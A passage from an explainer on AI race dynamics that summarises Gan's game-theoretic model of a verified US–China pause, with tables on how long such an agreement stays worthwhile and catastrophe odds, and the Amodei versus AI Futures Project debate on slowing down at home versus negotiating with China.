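| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up. The visible capability gap hasn't changed by then. That date depends heavily on the terms.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
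|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

If inspections cost half as much, an agreement could start even between countries with equal compute. Growth in chips determines how long an agreement lasts, so one that also limited new chips could last much longer.

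Removing the incentive to cheat also provides only weak safety. At the minimum level of inspections, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would mean a loss of about 5.2 on Gan's scale for each country, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The leader's threat to restart if the follower cheats can itself be time-inconsistent. In Gan's main scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower knows this, so inspections can't deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. With these risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

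These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the national values for illustration. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the baseline, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the climb first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The more reliable lesson is that a release condition based only on safety may take longer to meet than the agreement can last.

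### Is slowing down at home enough?

Despite their argument in late 2026, Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous models. They disagree about how much a country can achieve before it has a deal with China.

Amodei argues that slowing down was pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. International coordination is the third step of his plan, though he doesn't think the steps have to happen strictly in order. He opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and in the meantime he wants to keep export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with what he takes to be Amodei's position, that the US has a large enough advantage to take reasonable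 precautions. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly describes democracies as having a "substantial lead in compute".

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland admits that Amodei never explicitly says domestic action is enough, and that he is inferring this from how little the November essay discusses international coordination.

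Gan's results give each side some support. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the climb. If the danger from the follower continues until it also finishes, the chance of catastrophe after the 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

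The type of domestic rule also matters. When the follower keeps racing, Gan's risk ceiling for the leader raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a long lag on the models used for research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, so the follower catches up just when the systems are most dangerous. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter lag, so its effect would be smaller, but the pattern is still a good reason to slow down early instead of late. A rule that gives 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the chance to 41 percent.

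The dispute therefore depends mostly on how long the safety work will take. If a year is enough, the US can probably slow down alone. If it takes many years, the US needs an agreement with China. Gan's baseline agreement lasts less than 19 months, far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan. Nobody knows which estimate is right, but the US could start both a domestic slowdown and negotiations with China now.
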